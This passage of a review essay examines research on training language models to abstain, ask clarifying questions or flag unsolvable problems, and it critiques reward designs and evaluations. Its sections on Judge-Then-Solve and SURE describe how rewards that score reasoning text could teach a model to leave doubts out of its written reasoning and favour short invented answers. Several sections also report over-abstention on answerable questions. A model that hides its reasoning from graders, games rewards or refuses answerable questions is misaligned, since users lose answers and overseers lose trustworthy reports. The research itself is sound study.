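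Tong and colleagues acknowledge the shared rubric but reply that the test problems are separate from the training problems, so the models can't have memorized them. They say readers should treat the lead over IDK-RL as a gain under this rubric, and they call for independent scoring. As further support, they report that human labels matched the GPT-5 judge on about 95% of a sample of Qwen3-235B's responses, close to the agreement rate for GPT-5's own responses.

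This reply addresses memorization and careless judging, but the objection is about the reward values. People can agree that a response is a question without agreeing that a question should earn twice the reward of an abstention. The human check also didn't include responses from the trained models, which may have learned phrasing that the training judge scored highly. ACA-RL's 43-point lead over plain PPO on MPB is too large to depend on the exact reward values, but its 3-point lead over IDK-RL in the same model could easily disappear with different ones.

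### Questions that get a reply

A more independent test is to answer the model's question and see whether it can then solve the problem. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this in training and testing. A second language model, given the original problem, plays the user and supplies only the information that the first model requests.

One of their problems shows that a model can ask a question without finding what is missing. Axel has 50 silver pesos. Anna has twice as many silver pesos as Axel and 40 more gold pesos, and the task is to find how many pesos they have in total. The problem omits the number of gold pesos Axel has. Before training, Qwen3-8B asked whether gold and silver pesos were equal in value, was told "No", and answered 150. After training, it asked how many gold pesos Axel had. The reply was 80, which gives Anna 100 silver and 120 gold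 pesos and a total of 350 for the two of them.

The reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The model gets another 0.5 for asking about an unanswerable problem and loses 0.5 for asking about an answerable one. The table shows results on GSM-MC, a set of 1,368 grade-school problems with one fact removed, and on ordinary GSM8K. The two smaller models had warm-up finetuning before GRPO, and the 8B model had GRPO alone.

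| Model | Flawed problems: asks | Flawed problems: solves after the reply | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: asks needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.7% → 97.0% | 0.2% → 74.0% | 87.8% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.4% → 96.4% | 0.2% → 74.5% | 64.1% → 75.7% | 0.1% → 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 99.1% | 44.9% → 85.5% | 94.6% → 92.3% | 0.1% → 5.0% |

Unlike Tong and colleagues, Wang and colleagues measured false alarms directly. Qwen3-8B asked needless questions on 5.0% of the GSM8K problems and lost 2.35 points of accuracy, exactly what it lost under ACA-RL. This makes false alarms a more plausible explanation for the ACA-RL loss. Llama's gain of nearly 12 points is hard to interpret for the same reason as Abstain-R1's, because without a run on solvable problems alone, we can't tell how much its needless questions lowered its accuracy.

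Asking a question is also much easier than solving the problem. On a harder set with irrelevant details added, Qwen3-8B asked a question on 94.8% of the flawed problems but solved only 49.4% of them. Poor questions probably explain part of the gap, although the irrelevant details could also have caused errors in the calculation.

*Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIL, a method that allows the model up to four turns. When the model detects a gap, it gives "insufficient information" as its boxed answer, and the program then supplies the sentence that was deleted from the problem. Detecting the gap on the first turn adds 0.3 to the reward, and this amount halves with each earlier turn spent on something else. Solving the problem afterward adds 0.7. Requesting information when the problem is complete subtracts 2.

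GRIL raised the share of flawed GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct detected from 4.6% to 90.8%, and the share it eventually solved from 1.8% to 61.6%. Without any training, a prompt warning that information might be missing raised these shares to 45.7% and 21.0%. The program supplies the missing sentence whatever the model writes about the gap, so these results don't show that the model could have asked for it. The model is also told to try again when it answers a flawed problem, which hints that something is wrong.

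Qiu and colleagues report that, on an even mixture of complete and flawed problems, the trained model caught 86.1% of the flawed ones and that 96.1% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that false alarms were rare, at about 3.5% of the complete problems. The corresponding rate for the 3-billion-parameter model is 1.7%. Accuracy on ordinary GSM8K rose from 52.0% to 69.7% in the smaller model, but again no model was trained on complete problems alone for comparison.

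The bonus for early detection can reduce the share of problems solved. In a comparison of two runs, removing the decay raised that share from 61.7% to 65.9%, but it lowered detection from 93.6% to 89.4% and made responses almost twice as long. A model that spends more time on a problem before reporting that a fact is missing may be better prepared to use that fact once it is given.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) bases its reward mainly on what the model asks for, which GRIL doesn't check. Each flawed query comes with a list of missing items. On any turn before the last, a question earns 1.0 if it covers the whole list, 0.8 if it covers part of it and −0.8 if it covers none. Answering too early earns −2. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model obtained every missing item before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%, and its accuracy rose from 33.2%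 to 61.5%.

The same model became worse at recognizing when it didn't need to ask a question. On clearly specified tasks from another test, IN3, the share it handled without a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. A second model, trained to correct false claims in the query, fell to 50%. All the scores on these tasks are multiples of one eighth, so there were probably only eight tasks, and the true rates are very uncertain. But a decline makes sense, because Zhao and colleagues appear to have trained only on flawed queries, where an immediate answer always lost 2 points. In contrast, half of GRIL's training problems were complete, and a needless question about one of them was penalized more than any other mistake.

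## Evidence from the model's written reasoning

Many models write in their reasoning that a problem is missing a fact, then give a number a few thousand words later anyway. Training that rewards abstention could therefore work by making models better at noticing flaws, or by making them act on flaws they already notice, for example by asking for the missing fact. Final answers alone don't distinguish these two effects, so several groups have studied the reasoning itself.

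### Doubts that don't reach the answer

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed a number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and compared models' responses to the altered and intact versions. GPT-4o judged whether each response abstained. For models with visible reasoning, it also judged whether any step expressed doubt that the problem could be solved.

| Model | Tokens, intact problem | Tokens, number removed | Expresses doubt | Abstains |
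|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | Not measured | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | Not measured | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | Not measured | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 83.3% | 24.6% |

The four reasoning models wrote roughly 2.5 to 4.5 times as much when a number was missing. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote about as much with or without the number. Even when given only the question "What is the value of $a$?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and then answered 2.

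On at least 79% of the flawed GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning expressed doubt about the problem, but the model still didn't abstain. The first doubt appeared on average in the second of about 54 reasoning steps, early enough for the model to act on it.

A doubt is weaker evidence than a recognized flaw, since a cautious model might question every problem. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the models doubted the intact problems, but their word counts suggest the doubts were not routine. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per flawed problem and 4 times per intact one, a much larger difference than its longer responses to flawed problems would produce.

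A small number of examples can also teach another model to carry on with flawed problems. After Fan and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, it wrote longer responses to GSM8K problems and abstained less on the flawed ones.

### Interrupting the reasoning

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* gives more direct evidence. It tested five open models on 1,000 flawed SUM problems, with a 10,000-token limit and permission to answer "I don't know".

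| Model | Abstains | Invents an answer | Reaches no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

All five models failed more often by running out of tokens than by inventing an answer, so a low abstention rate doesn't always mean that a model made something up.

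The researchers then interrupted the failed responses at many points and asked for an immediate answer. Qwen3-8B said "I don't know" at least once in 53% of the unfinished responses and 45% of those that ended in an invented answer. These rates are weak evidence that the model had knowledge it failed to use, because a long response offers many chances to say "I don't know" once. Averaged over all the stopping points, the rates were only 11% and 14%, compared with 80% in responses that ended in a correct abstention. The model seems to have occasionally considered abstaining without settling on it.

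When the researchers asked the models at these points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models gave a correct explanation for 81–99% of the problems. But the request revealed that the problem had a flaw, so the result shows that the models could find a flaw once they knew there was one, which is much easier than suspecting it unprompted.

In the third test, a simple classifier, or probe, used the models' internal activations to distinguish flawed problems from sound ones. Its accuracy rose during the reasoning to above 80% for most of the models. The activations therefore contained information about the flaw, although a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. SUM's editing style may also have helped the probe.

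The researchers used the probe in a remedy that requires no further training. When the probe detects a flaw, a program inserts an instruction to make no assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if information is missing, and then ends the reasoning. On SUM's test problems, this raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate from 47% to 75% and left its accuracy on solvable problems almost unchanged. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention rate rose from 21% to 74%, and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The models evidently had much of the ability to abstain before any reinforcement learning for it.

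Ending the reasoning early without the instruction worked less well. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose to 59%, but its rate of invented answers also rose, from 17% to 30%, possibly because a model that has to stop early guesses sooner.

The remedy may add little when the prompt already contains a similar instruction. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a prompt that told the model to stop and abstain as soon as it found information missing. The abstention rate was 79.2% with the remedy and 79.4% without it. With the remedy, the model also abstained on 33.3% of the answerable questions.

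### Separating detection from abstention

Gu and colleagues turned the difference between noticing and acting into two measurements. The detection rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the reasoning recognizes that information is missing or ambiguous. The overall abstention rate is the share on which the final answer abstains. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of detections that the model acts on, because nearly every abstention follows a detection. Five annotators found no exceptions in a sample of 200 abstentions. (Peng and colleagues also report a "detection rate", but theirs counts final answers of "unsolvable".)

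In one study, two models were trained with GRPO on Fan and colleagues' data, which mixes missing-premise problems with sound ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, −1 for a false abstention and 0 otherwise. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, the abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6%.

The paper gives two figures for the model's detection rate after this training, 77.8% in the text and 69.4% in the tables. The 69.4% figure fits the paper's statement that the model acted on 91.7% of its detections. The remaining gap between detection and abstention is about 14 percentage points if the detection rate is 77.8%, or 6 if it is 69.4%.

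With either figure, most of the improvement came from the model acting on more of the flaws it detected. Before training, it detected 52.9% of the flaws and acted on 40.0% of those detections, which gives the 21.1% abstention rate. Raising only the detection rate to 69.4% would have increased abstention to about 28%, while raising only the share of detections acted on to 91.7% would have increased it to about 49%.

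These numbers come from a model judge's reading of the reasoning. On 300 responses, its verdicts on detection matched human labels 95.7% of the time. But the judge's prompt stated that the question lacked necessary information, so the judge may have counted vague remarks as detections, and the human annotators followed similar guidelines. Gu and colleagues don't report how often the judge finds a "detection" in responses to sound questions.

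### A required judgment before solving

Judge-Then-Solve makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. The model lists what the question provides, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain.

In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the model has to say how many are left. A model that starts calculating might well assume 12 slices, the smallest number that divides evenly, and answer 3, but with 24 slices the answer would be 8. The trained format puts the question about the total before the calculation.

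A warm-up on 1,091 examples teaches the format, and GRPO then adds up four rewards. The model gets 1 for following the format and another 1 if its final response is consistent with its judgment. If it satisfies both conditions, the reward from the plain GRPO run applies as well. The fourth part, a small length term, changes the total by at most 0.1. Leaving that out, a response in the right format earns:

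| Problem | Judgment | Final response | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Abstains | 3 |
| Unanswerable | Answerable | Gives an answer | 2 |
| Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Gives an answer | 1 |
| Unanswerable | Answerable | Abstains | 1 |
| Solvable | Answerable | Correct answer | 3 |
| Solvable | Answerable | Wrong answer | 2 |
| Solvable | Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 |

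Gu and colleagues want to remove the failure in the third row, which earns less than inventing an answer without noticing anything wrong. The model can therefore earn more either by abstaining, for a reward of 3, or by writing "ANSWERABLE" and inventing an answer, for a reward of 2. Both close the gap between detection and abstention, but only abstaining helps the user. A high share of detections that lead to abstention is therefore an improvement only if the detection rate hasn't fallen.

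The length term applies only to failures. It slightly favors shorter responses among those that wrongly answer unanswerable problems, and longer ones among those that answer solvable problems incorrectly or abstain. The term is small next to rewards of 1 to 3, but if all eight responses to a flawed problem judge it answerable and invent an answer, only the length term separates their rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then turns these tiny differences into full-sized advantages, so the update favors the shortest invented answers.

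### What the judgment adds and costs

The next table gives results for both models on Fan and colleagues' test problems and four AbstentionBench sets, including one on medical diagnosis. "Instruction only" means prompting the model, without training, to check first that it has all the necessary information. "False" is the false abstention rate.

| Method | Qwen3 detects | Qwen3 abstains | Qwen3 false | DeepSeek 14B detects | DeepSeek 14B abstains | DeepSeek 14B false |
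|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% |
| GRPO with warm-up and length term | 78.0% | 69.2% | 1.6% | 67.9% | 61.1% | 2.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve, no length term | 70.3% | 67.7% | 4.1% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 5.9% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |

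The instruction alone did as well as plain GRPO, or slightly better. Like the results from interrupting the reasoning, this suggests that the models could already detect many flaws and mainly had to be prompted to act on them.

Judge-Then-Solve nearly eliminated the gap in both models, but in different ways. In the DeepSeek model, detection rose by about 21 points and abstention by 27 compared with GRPO with warm-up and the length term. In Qwen3, detection fell by 5 points and abstention rose by only 3, so much of the gap closed because the model wrote down fewer detections. The reward allows the gap to close this way, and shorter responses also give the model less space to write stray doubts. But each method was trained only once, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

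The length term seems to have helped despite its odd incentive, raising abstention by 5 points in Qwen3 and 9 in the DeepSeek model. It also halved the length of responses to solvable problems.

The loss of accuracy on solvable questions is probably larger than reported. The "correct rate" falls from 97.5% before training to 93.4% after Judge-Then-Solve in Qwen3, and from 91.8% to 86.8% in the DeepSeek model, which Gu and colleagues describe as a mild trade-off. However, after warm-up alone, Qwen3 answered only 76.8% of the solvable questions but had a correct rate of 89.0%. A model can't correctly answer more questions than it attempts, so the rate must cover only the questions it answered. Multiplying the correct rate after Judge-Then-Solve by the share of solvable questions answered gives an accuracy of about 88% for Qwen3 and 80% for the DeepSeek model, losses of about 9 and 12 points.

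By the same calculation, GRPO with warm-up and the length term gives Qwen3 an accuracy of about 93%. Requiring the judgment therefore lowered this model's accuracy by about 5 points and raised its abstention by 3, which is worthwhile only if most questions are unanswerable. For the DeepSeek model, it lowered accuracy by about 9 points and raised abstention by 27, which is worthwhile if at least a quarter of the questions are unanswerable and a justified abstention is worth as much as a correct answer.

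Plain GRPO on missing-premise data did not visibly hurt performance on hard mathematics. Gu and colleagues gave each model eight attempts at each of 450 problems from Omni-Math, an olympiad collection. The share solved at least once rose from 86.4% to 86.9% in Qwen3 and from 76.7% to 77.8% in the DeepSeek model, gains of two and five problems. But because one success in eight attempts is enough, this score could hide many false abstentions. Unproductive hesitation in the models' reasoning, as rated by a model judge, fell by 40% and 28%, respectively.

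### How long people take

Judge-Then-Solve saves effort by first deciding whether a question is answerable. Tsvilodub and colleagues ask how much effort an unanswerable question deserves, using people as a reference point. They recruited 126 participants online and analyzed the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw six questions from a pool of 24, half of them grade-school mathematics and half common sense. Participants marked each one "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

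Participants recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both kinds. The estimated difference was 3%, and a difference of more than about 20% is unlikely. All the reasoning models in the study abstained less reliably than the participants and wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

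The comparison is rough because the times include typing and the participants had just seen an example of each kind of question. The models had a similar advantage because their prompt warned that information might be missing.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then used a model judge to find where a missing fact first came up in the models' reasoning. The judge read the reasoning sentence by sentence and found a mention within about the first quarter, so the rest might be unnecessary.

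This estimate could be too early, because the first sentence the judge flags counts as the first mention even if the flag is wrong. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on more than 700 sentences that one of the authors had labeled. If it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary sentences, independently of each other, it would flag at least one of the first ten 75% of the time. This objection applies less to Fan and colleagues' similar finding, because DeepSeek-R1's first doubt came so early that only a very high error rate could have produced it by accident.

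### Penalizing the reasoning that follows

SURE, short for "sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency", is Tsvilodub and colleagues' reward for stopping once the reasoning mentions a missing fact. If the reasoning has $n$ sentences and sentence $k$ is the first such mention, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where acc is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. If the judge finds no mention, the last term is zero. The next table applies the formula to a missing-premise problem.

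| Reasoning | Final response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops after 12 | Abstains | 0.92 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops after 40 | Abstains | 0.63 |
| Never mentions the gap | Invents an answer | 0.50 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops after 40 | Invents an answer | 0.13 |

As in Judge-Then-Solve, mentioning the gap and then answering earns less than never mentioning it. The penalty also applies to solvable problems, so a model that writes "the price isn't given", finds the price two lines later and solves the problem earns less than one that never raised the concern. Under both methods, the reasoning text affects the reward, so a model could learn to leave its doubts out of the text. Fewer written doubts after such training would then be poor evidence that the model had fewer doubts.

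Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether the models used another loophole, mentioning the gap later so that less reasoning followed it. The first mention stayed at about the same place in three models and moved earlier in the fourth.

They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mix of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable, and compared SURE with two simpler rewards. One scores only the final response, and the other also subtracts a little for each token above a minimum length. Reasoning lengths and accuracy changes in the table are averages over all four models. The abstention rates come from the three 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective and false-premise questions.

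| Training | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | | 69% |
| Final response only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points | 85% |
| With length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points | 84% |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points | 77% |

According to the abstract, SURE improves abstention by 14.7% and shortens reasoning by 44% on average. It is unclear from the abstract whether the 14.7% is in percentage points, and the average rise in the results section is 17.5 points. The 14.7% can't be that same rise expressed as a relative increase, because the starting rate would have to be 119%. The 17.5-point figure appears in a passage about all three rewards, so 14.7 points may be the gain from SURE alone.

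SURE combines fairly short reasoning with accuracy close to that of the simplest reward. The length penalty cut reasoning by 78% but lost three times as much accuracy. Both simpler rewards produced more abstention than SURE on AbstentionBench, and the length penalty also did so in three of the four models on missing-premise versions of GSM8K problems.

Two other results raise doubts about whether SURE's loss of accuracy is small. In a separate test on 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B trained with SURE abstained on 18.4% of the answerable ones. The appendix also lists the same model's accuracy on GSM8K as 95.4% after 20 training steps and 76.2% after 200. Either the training made the model considerably worse at easy problems, or the two figures come from different tests.

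### When the contradiction comes late

Judge-Then-Solve and SURE assume that a model can detect a flaw early. This is reasonable when a problem omits the number of pizza slices, but a contradiction may appear only during the solution. One example is Peng and colleagues' altered contest problem about the number 5694, which DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly labeled unsolvable.

In that problem, $N$ is the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 when any one of its digits is changed to 1. The task is to find $Q+R$, where $Q$ and $R$ are the quotient and remainder when $N$ is divided by 1,000. If the digits of $N$ are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, changing the first to 1 subtracts $1000(a-1)$, so this amount must leave the same remainder as $N$ when divided by 7. The same is true of $100(b-1)$, $10(c-1)$ and $d-1$ for the other digits. These conditions give $a=5$, $b=6$, $d=4$ and either $c=2$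 or $c=9$. The greatest such number is 5694, so $Q+R$ is 699.

The added condition is that $N$ and $Q+R$ leave the same remainder when divided by 7. Since $N=1000Q+R$, the difference between $N$ and $Q+R$ is $999Q$, which must be a multiple of 7. But 999 isn't a multiple of 7, so $Q$ has to be. $Q$ is the first digit of $N$, so the added condition requires a first digit of 7, while the original condition requires 5.

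Listing the premises would reveal nothing wrong here, because the problem defines every quantity and each condition is fine on its own. A model using Judge-Then-Solve would probably write "ANSWERABLE" and start solving, unless it did most of the algebra inside the judgment. The format allows that, but the warm-up examples are short audits.

If the model found the contradiction while solving the problem and abstained, its response would conflict with its earlier judgment and earn a reward of 1, whereas ignoring the contradiction and answering 699 would earn 2. Judge-Then-Solve therefore discourages the late discovery that this problem requires. Letting the model revise its judgment at the end, and scoring only the revised judgment, would remove this incentive but would probably lengthen the reasoning.

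SURE handles the case better. A model that finds the contradiction in the last few sentences of its reasoning and then abstains loses almost no reward, because little reasoning follows the discovery. SURE's judge checks only for statements that information is missing, so it might not flag the contradiction. The abstention would then earn the full reward of 1.

DeepSeek-V3.2's response shows that a model can make such a late discovery. Peng and colleagues present the response as evidence for their training method, but they didn't train DeepSeek-V3.2. Their own 4-billion-parameter model still missed about 60% of the contradictory contest problems after training.

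Neither Judge-Then-Solve nor SURE has a reported result on contradictions of this kind. Such a test would also need a different judge of the reasoning, because one that looks for missing facts could record that DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to detect the flaw when it had correctly found it but never wrote that a fact was missing.

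## Tests outside the training problems

Tests on unfamiliar material can show whether a model has learned to check premises or has only become readier to say "I don't know". If it has learned to check premises, it should also notice a false assumption in a factual question or an impossible sliding puzzle. The tests must also count how often the model abstains on questions it could answer, because a model that is only readier to abstain will do so more on everything.

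### Factual questions without an answer

In the SUM experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on math problems, 10% of them flawed. It then abstained on 94% of the unanswerable factual questions in SelfAware, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Song and colleagues conclude that their models reason about whether a question can be answered and are not "simply learning surface-level heuristics".

| Model | SelfAware, ordinary training | SelfAware, 10% mix | SUM test, 10% mix |
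|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% | 1% |

SelfAware's creators collected 2,858 candidate questions from question-and-answer websites and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all considered unanswerable. Some are about the future, and others are philosophical or a matter of taste. The dataset also has 2,337 answerable questions, chosen to be close in meaning to the unanswerable ones. Song and colleagues report results only for the unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%.

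Accuracy on solvable problems shows that the model doesn't abstain on every mathematics problem, but there is no equivalent check for factual questions. Because the training was entirely mathematical, the model could have learned to say "I don't know" whenever it has nothing to calculate. It would then answer "Where are all aliens located?" correctly but also say "I don't know" when asked "What is the capital of Australia?"

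The smallest model's results give some reason to suspect this. Its abstention on SelfAware rose by 19 points, although it barely learned to find the flaws in the mathematics problems it was trained on. SelfAware has more than 1,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a rise of that size, but another training run might have given a different result.

Scoring the answerable questions would help, but a model might still tell them from the unanswerable ones by style alone, since Kamiński and colleagues' word-frequency classifier separated the two kinds well.

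Liang and colleagues later tested Abstain-R1 on SelfAware and, following Song and colleagues, scored only the unanswerable questions. Training raised abstention from 82.3% to 91.4%. Even before training, the 3-billion-parameter model abstained more often than any of the larger models in the comparison, including DeepSeek-V3 (72.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (63.8%). But on Abstain-Test, the same untrained model had abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, so a high SelfAware score is poor evidence that a model can distinguish between them.

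The prompt also strongly affects how often a model abstains. With Liang and colleagues' prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 71.2% of the SelfAware questions without further training. In Song and colleagues' setup, the same model initially abstained on an average of at most about 20% of questions across three test sets. Its rate on UMWP was 30%, so its rate on SelfAware can't have been much above 30%. A different prompt might produce much of the gain that Song and colleagues attribute to training.

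### Tests that count false abstentions

Abstain-QA is more informative because Liang and colleagues scored both kinds of question. Its multiple-choice questions fall into three subsets. CQA covers the Carnatic classical music of southern India, MMLU covers standard academic subjects, and PopQA covers facts about well-known and obscure people, places and things. Liang and colleagues removed the "I don't know" choice from the original questions so that the model had to abstain without being offered that option.

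| Subset | Abstention on unanswerable questions | False abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQA | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% | 20.1% → 20.4% |
| MMLU | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% | 56.7% → 57.7% |
| PopQA | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% | 77.6% → 77.4% |
| All | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% | 52.9% → 53.3% |

The PopQA result is good evidence that the model abstains selectively. Its abstention rate rose by 25 percentage points on unanswerable questions but only 3 points on answerable ones, and accuracy barely changed. A general increase in "I don't know" responses would not produce such a large difference.

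But PopQA accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. Abstention on MMLU didn't improve, and on CQA it rose almost as much for answerable questions as for unanswerable ones. Liang and colleagues cite CQA as evidence that the abstention policy transfers to new subjects. A simpler explanation is that the model abstains because it has very little information about Carnatic music. Those abstentions may be appropriate, but they are weak evidence that the model checks whether a question can be answered.

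It is also unclear how much of the PopQA gain came from the reward. Abstain-R1's reinforcement learning used only mathematics, but its warm-up examples also covered medicine, biology, ethics, fact-checking and world knowledge, and some came from a collection of questions with no known answer. Liang and colleagues compared the warm-up with the full training only on Abstain-Test, so the warm-up alone might have produced the PopQA gain. The flawed training problems in the SUM experiment were all mathematical, so it is a purer test of transfer from mathematics to facts, but it lacks the false abstention rate needed to interpret the result.

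### Unfamiliar puzzles

Peng and colleagues tested their UnsolvableRL models on two kinds of puzzle that were not in the training data. In Zebra Logic puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out a full arrangement, such as who lives in which house. In the 8-Puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid to put them in order. Each test had 100 unsolvable puzzles and about as many solvable ones.

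| Model | Zebra Logic solved | Zebra Logic detected | 8-Puzzle solved | 8-Puzzle detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% → 8.8% | 69.0% → 87.0% | 21.6% → 26.4% | 0.0% → 15.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.0% → 5.3% | 36.0% → 47.3% | 0.8% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, for comparison | 94.5% | 91.0% | 40.2% | 79.0% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the ability to verify solvability transfers to unseen tasks. The Zebra Logic results weakly support this. The larger model detects 87.0% of the unsolvable puzzles but solves only 8.8% of the solvable ones, so it could be labeling as many as 91.2% of the solvable ones unsolvable. The paper doesn't report the actual rate. The mean of the model's two scores is 47.9%, slightly below the 50% that a program would get by always printing "unsolvable".

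DeepSeek-V3.2 detects only slightly more of the unsolvable Zebra Logic puzzles, but it also solves 94.5% of the solvable ones. This means it wrongly rejects at most 5.5% of the solvable puzzles, which makes its detection score far more convincing.

The 8-Puzzle shows why learning that a puzzle might be impossible is not enough. In the usual version, half of all arrangements can never be put in order. A solver can prove that a particular board is one of these by reading the tiles row by row and counting the pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one. A sideways move doesn't change this count, and a vertical move carries one tile past two others, which changes the count by two or leaves it the same. An odd count therefore stays odd and can never reach zero, the count for the ordered board. For example, a board that is in order except for a swapped 7 and 8 has a count of one,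 so it can't be solved.

Without this argument, a solver would have to explore all 181,440 arrangements reachable from the board. Peng and colleagues' training puzzles required other kinds of proof, such as finding the blocked passage in a maze or a disconnected part of a network. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model still missed about 84% of the impossible 8-Puzzles, and the smaller model's detection rate hardly changed. The larger model's improvement from zero may mean that training made it more likely to consider impossibility in general, but that helps little if it can't prove that a puzzle is impossible.

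### Medical questions

One of Liang and colleagues' medical examples is a 67-year-old woman with "worsening visual loss". The description leaves out how quickly her sight is failing and whether the loss affects the center or edge of her vision. Models without abstention training often filled in such details and chose a diagnosis, while Abstain-R1 replied that several causes remained possible. However, medicine was not a new subject for Abstain-R1, because its warm-up had included medical questions.

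Gu and colleagues trained Judge-Then-Solve mainly on mathematics and tested it on MedIQ, a collection of diagnostic questions. MedIQ could have been a demanding test of transfer, but they report its result only as part of an average. That average also includes history, mathematics and science questions from AbstentionBench and problems similar to the training data, with larger sets counting for more. So the large overall gain in abstention doesn't show how much the models improved on medical questions, or how many answerable medical questions they declined to answer.

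The mathematics and science questions also differ only partly from the training problems. Their subject may be new, but they were made by deleting context, so they have the same type of flaw as the training problems, which lacked a premise.

Gu and colleagues do report one measure, entropy, separately for AbstentionBench. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when one word is almost certain. On the flawed AbstentionBench questions, average entropy rose from 0.40 before training to 0.84 after Judge-Then-Solve. On the problems similar to the training data, it rose from 0.28 to 0.45. They interpret the higher values as greater awareness of uncertainty.

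One example asks for the probability that three points are all less than a circle's radius apart, without saying how the points are chosen. If they are chosen independently and uniformly along the circle, the answer is 1/12. The untrained model and the one trained with plain GRPO made the usual assumptions and tried to solve the problem. The Judge-Then-Solve model abstained, and its entropy was highest around words about the missing details.

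This is suggestive, but entropy also depends on the kind of text a model writes. After Judge-Then-Solve, responses to flawed questions were much shorter and were mostly prose about what was missing. There are usually more ways to word an explanation than to continue a calculation, so entropy could rise without any improvement in judgment.

### Evidence that doesn't support a claim

In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) studied the task of deciding whether the available evidence supports a causal claim. These judgments are less clear-cut than mathematical answers, which are easy to check against a key. The flawed claims had defects such as survivorship bias, where the data leave out the cases that failed, or confounding, where a third factor could explain the result.

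Yin compared four models with 14 billion parameters. The first was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the second was a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, a general reasoning model. The third was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after warm-up finetuning on 1,063 examples followed by GRPO. The fourth was a placebo, which had the same training except that Yin shuffled the warm-up answers so that they no longer matched their prompts. Some test prompts asked the model to evaluate the claim. Others told it to act on the analysis, so the model had to raise any objection without being asked.

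| Model | Rejects flawed claims when told to act | Rejects flawed claims when asked to evaluate | Rejects sound claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 75–85% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning | 10% | 60–75% | 28.5% |
| Trained | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Placebo | 5% | 7.5% | 91.1% |

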